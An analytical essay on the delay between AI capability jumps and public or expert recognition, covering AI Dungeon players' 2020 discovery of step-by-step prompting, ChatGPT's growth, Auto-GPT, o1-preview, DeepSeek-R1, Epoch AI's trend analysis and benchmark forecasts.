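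UBS's other estimates fit a January total of 123 million monthly users better than one of 100 million. Gizmodo reports those estimates as about 57 million monthly users in December, and daily visitors rising from about 6 million in December to 13 million by the end of January. Daily visitors therefore grew by a factor of 2.2. Monthly users grew by the same factor if the January total was 123 million, but only by 1.8 if it was 100 million, so 100 million may simply be a milestone that ChatGPT had passed. All these figures are based on one analytics firm's data, and they count people who visited once out of curiosity along with regular users.

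In December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced a rival called Bard. Google already knew what language models could do, since its researchers had published PaLM and the main papers on chain of thought earlier in 2022. It learned from ChatGPT how many people wanted to use such a model, which it could not have learned from a benchmark.

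### What AI Dungeon players found in 2020

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story as the player types. In July 2020 its subscribers, who paid about $6 a week, could play with GPT-3. Some of them ignored the game and used it as a general-purpose model, much as people would use ChatGPT 28 months later. Marginal Revolution's *GPT-3, etc* (2020), a post on a popular economics blog, printed a reader's email reporting that these players had got GPT-3 to write code, teach pharmacology, write poetry and translate between English, French and Chinese. The reader thought that future textbooks might date the first preliminary general AI to 2020 or 2021, while the blogger wrote that he had no opinion yet.

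Gwern, a writer who follows language models closely, reports in *NN Inner Monologue* that players also discovered step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication, when it had to answer directly. Players got it to solve some by inventing a conversation in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. Gwern says enthusiasts discussed this widely and that several academic groups later "rediscovered" it.

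Surviving records support the date. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists 2020 discussions on the anonymous forum 4chan and two social media posts from 17 July that year, more than a year before the scratchpad paper. One early post, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, which the directory attributes to Robertson, shows in detail how the technique worked. To get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, Robertson first asked it how to break the problem down, then ran two sessions in AI Dungeon, one to return the first number in the list and one to keep a running total. With some coaching, this produced the right kind of result, though GPT-3 struggled to add large numbers and Robertson twice had to ask for a new answer.

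The same post helps explain why researchers might have ignored such claims. One reader, who had already failed to reproduce other players' best results, pasted Robertson's opening question into AI Dungeon and got a confused reply. Robertson replied that finding the right prompts wasn't trivial and admitted almost quitting several times. Another reader pointed out that the most widely shared examples would be those where the human's contribution was hardest to see. Since players could discard bad answers and post good ones, outsiders couldn't tell how often the method succeeded.

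The players seem to have been the first to discover that a general-purpose model could reason step by step without any further training. It would be too strong to say they invented step-by-step reasoning in language models, because Gwern's directory also includes a 2017 paper that trained a model to solve algebra problems by writing out its rationale. Wei and colleagues showed, 18 months after the players' discovery, how much the method helped and on which problems. The academics did not necessarily get the idea from the players, since both groups could have found it independently.

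Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper, and treats the gap as a case study in AI risk. A public model turned out to be much more capable than people had thought, so developers may not be able to reliably evaluate a model before they release it. AI Dungeon players found the technique within about two months of the GPT-3 paper, which suggests a slightly more hopeful conclusion, that a large and varied group of testers can discover an ability quickly. A developer would still have to watch what those testers find and measure it. General readers heard the story nearly six years after the discovery, when The Atlantic published an article on it in April 2026.

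### Auto-GPT attracted attention before agents worked well

Auto-GPT attracted wide attention before it was carefully tested. The program appeared at the end of March 2023, and within about a month more than 100,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub had starred it (roughly, bookmarked it). People had little to judge it by except demonstrations until November, when the GAIA paper reported the first careful test. Auto-GPT failed most of even the easiest questions.

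A star takes little effort and doesn't show that anyone used the program for real work. Still, the episode shows that attention is a poor measure of ability. People in April 2023 were right that a model could be run in a loop and told to pursue a goal, but GPT-4 wasn't reliable enough to get far. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, was the first model to reach an hour on METR's time horizon measure. Mass attention therefore came about 22 months early if a useful agent must handle hour-long tasks, but roughly on time if tasks of a few minutes are enough.

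### o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and specialists examined it straight away. That same day, Willison (2024) used the documentation to explain the new hidden reasoning, which users paid for but couldn't read, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. He asked people online for prompts that GPT-4o failed and o1-preview answered correctly. His two favourites asked the model to count the words in its own reply and to explain a joke about two cows, but he noted that great examples were still scarce. He expected to keep using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of his work.

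Jason Wei, lead author of the chain-of-thought paper, had moved to OpenAI and helped create o1. Willison quotes his warning that strong results on maths and science tests don't necessarily translate into "something that a user can feel". Even as a scientist, Wei found it hard to think of questions that GPT-4o got wrong and o1 got right, and whose answers he could check himself. Other users face the same difficulty once a model can handle most of what they usually ask, because they need harder questions to see an improvement and may not be able to check the answers.

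Within about a week of o1-preview's release, a journalist without access to OpenAI's internal tests had found both the o1 models' large gains and some of their lags. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* called o1-preview easily the biggest jump in reasoning since the original GPT-4. The model solved every text puzzle that the newsletter had used on earlier models. The journalist then wrote a program to generate long stories about people moving marbles between jars. GPT-4o could keep track of about 50 moves, and the o1 models could track up to 200. But the o1 models were no better at finding a route through a city with closed streets, and o1-preview was worse than GPT-4o at suggesting legal chess moves. The article also said the o1 models weren't noticeably better than other leading models at reasoning about language.

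Reasoning models drew mass attention when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, and 137 days after o1-preview's release, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, which took nearly $600 billion off the company's market value. R1 performed about as well as o1, so a difference in ability can't explain why R1's release alarmed investors and o1's didn't.

The market fall is an imperfect sign that people had noticed reasoning models, because investors were mainly worried about cost. They reasoned that if a Chinese company could build a leading model cheaply, the industry might need fewer of Nvidia's chips. Investors were also slow to notice the low cost estimate, about $5.6 million for V3's final training run, which DeepSeek had published a month earlier. R1 may have drawn attention to the figure, because anyone could use the model free in an app that displayed its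 whole chain of thought.

### A change of pace that took more than a year to confirm

Epoch AI's analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used data up to December 2025 and dated the speed-up to April 2024, 20 months before the data ended and five months before o1-preview. If progress jumped in September 2024, a method that fits two connected straight lines might place the bend earlier, because the second line has to start rising before it can reach the higher scores. In a later report, from April 2026, Epoch AI favoured such a jump.

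Some of the delay is unavoidable. Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 15 points a year after the change, around 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year, so the gap between the two trends grows by about 7 points a year. After three months the gap is less than 2 points, which one unusually good model could produce. A 7-point gap after a year is much harder to dismiss. The main test in Epoch AI's later report looks six months ahead, so it couldn't have fully assessed a change in September 2024 before March 2025.

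Most of the delay came from the lack of a suitable measure rather than from the time needed to detect a change statistically. Epoch AI introduced the index only in autumn 2025, about a year after o1-preview, and in its simulations the index detected a doubling of the pace within months. A similar change today could be noticed much sooner if it affects the abilities the index covers.

### What forecasters expected

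Forecasts are a useful check on surprise because people tend to remember their past expectations as more accurate than they were. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, where the best score was then 6.9%. Their median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. In log-odds, they expected a gain of about 0.7, and the actual gain was 2.6. They had predicted a score of about 52% for 2025, so progress was roughly three years ahead of their forecast.

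The 50.3% came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, and Google took the most common of its many answers to each problem. With a single answer per problem, it scored 33.6%, still far above the forecast. The forecasters had therefore underestimated some combination of a larger base model, more maths training and step-by-step reasoning, but the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Their forecast for MMLU was closer, at 57.1% against the best model's 67.5%. The error was larger on the test where written reasoning helps most, as the task-fit reading would suggest.

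Forecasters did not fully correct for these surprises. In a 2026 review, after all four jumps, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well experts and skilled amateurs predict events, concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts may not also underestimate AI's effects on the economy or on science, since benchmark scores can rise without much change in either.

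### Why people noticed late

ChatGPT is the best evidence that ease of use affects mass attention, because a very similar model came out the same week and attracted little notice. But ChatGPT was also free, so the comparison can't show whether the chat window or the price mattered more. DeepSeek's app was also both easy to use and free, so it can't settle the question either. Auto-GPT is a counterexample to both explanations, because it became famous within weeks even though users had to install it themselves and pay OpenAI for every call to the model.

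Access limits slowed the spread of o1-preview. Only paying subscribers could use it in ChatGPT, at first for 30 messages a week, and Willison reported that developers needed to have spent at least $1,000 with OpenAI to get access. Specialists still noticed it on the first day, so the limits mainly affected everyone else. In 2020, OpenAI admitted people to GPT-3 from a waiting list, but anyone could avoid the wait by subscribing to AI Dungeon, so researchers could easily have checked the players' claims.

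Standard benchmarks probably contributed most to the delays for instruction tuning and chain of thought, because they didn't show the improvements. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several ordinary language tests, so people who followed only those scores had no reason to expect ChatGPT's popularity. The GPT-3 paper tested arithmetic by asking for immediate answers, and the model looked bad at it. Gwern's rule for such cases is that "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence". By contrast, o1's benchmarks showed a large gain in maths, and specialists took it seriously at once.

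**Inattention.** In 2020 the evidence from AI Dungeon was public, and one of the best-known economics blogs had linked to it, but few people had a reason to take a game seriously. This probably changed with ChatGPT. Instruction tuning took almost two years to reach mass attention, while all the lags after November 2022 were under five months. There are only two later episodes, and they also differ in other ways. Still, greater attention is the simplest explanation for why Auto-GPT, an awkward and unreliable program, became famous four months after ChatGPT, when players getting GPT-3 to reason in 2020 had attracted so little interest.
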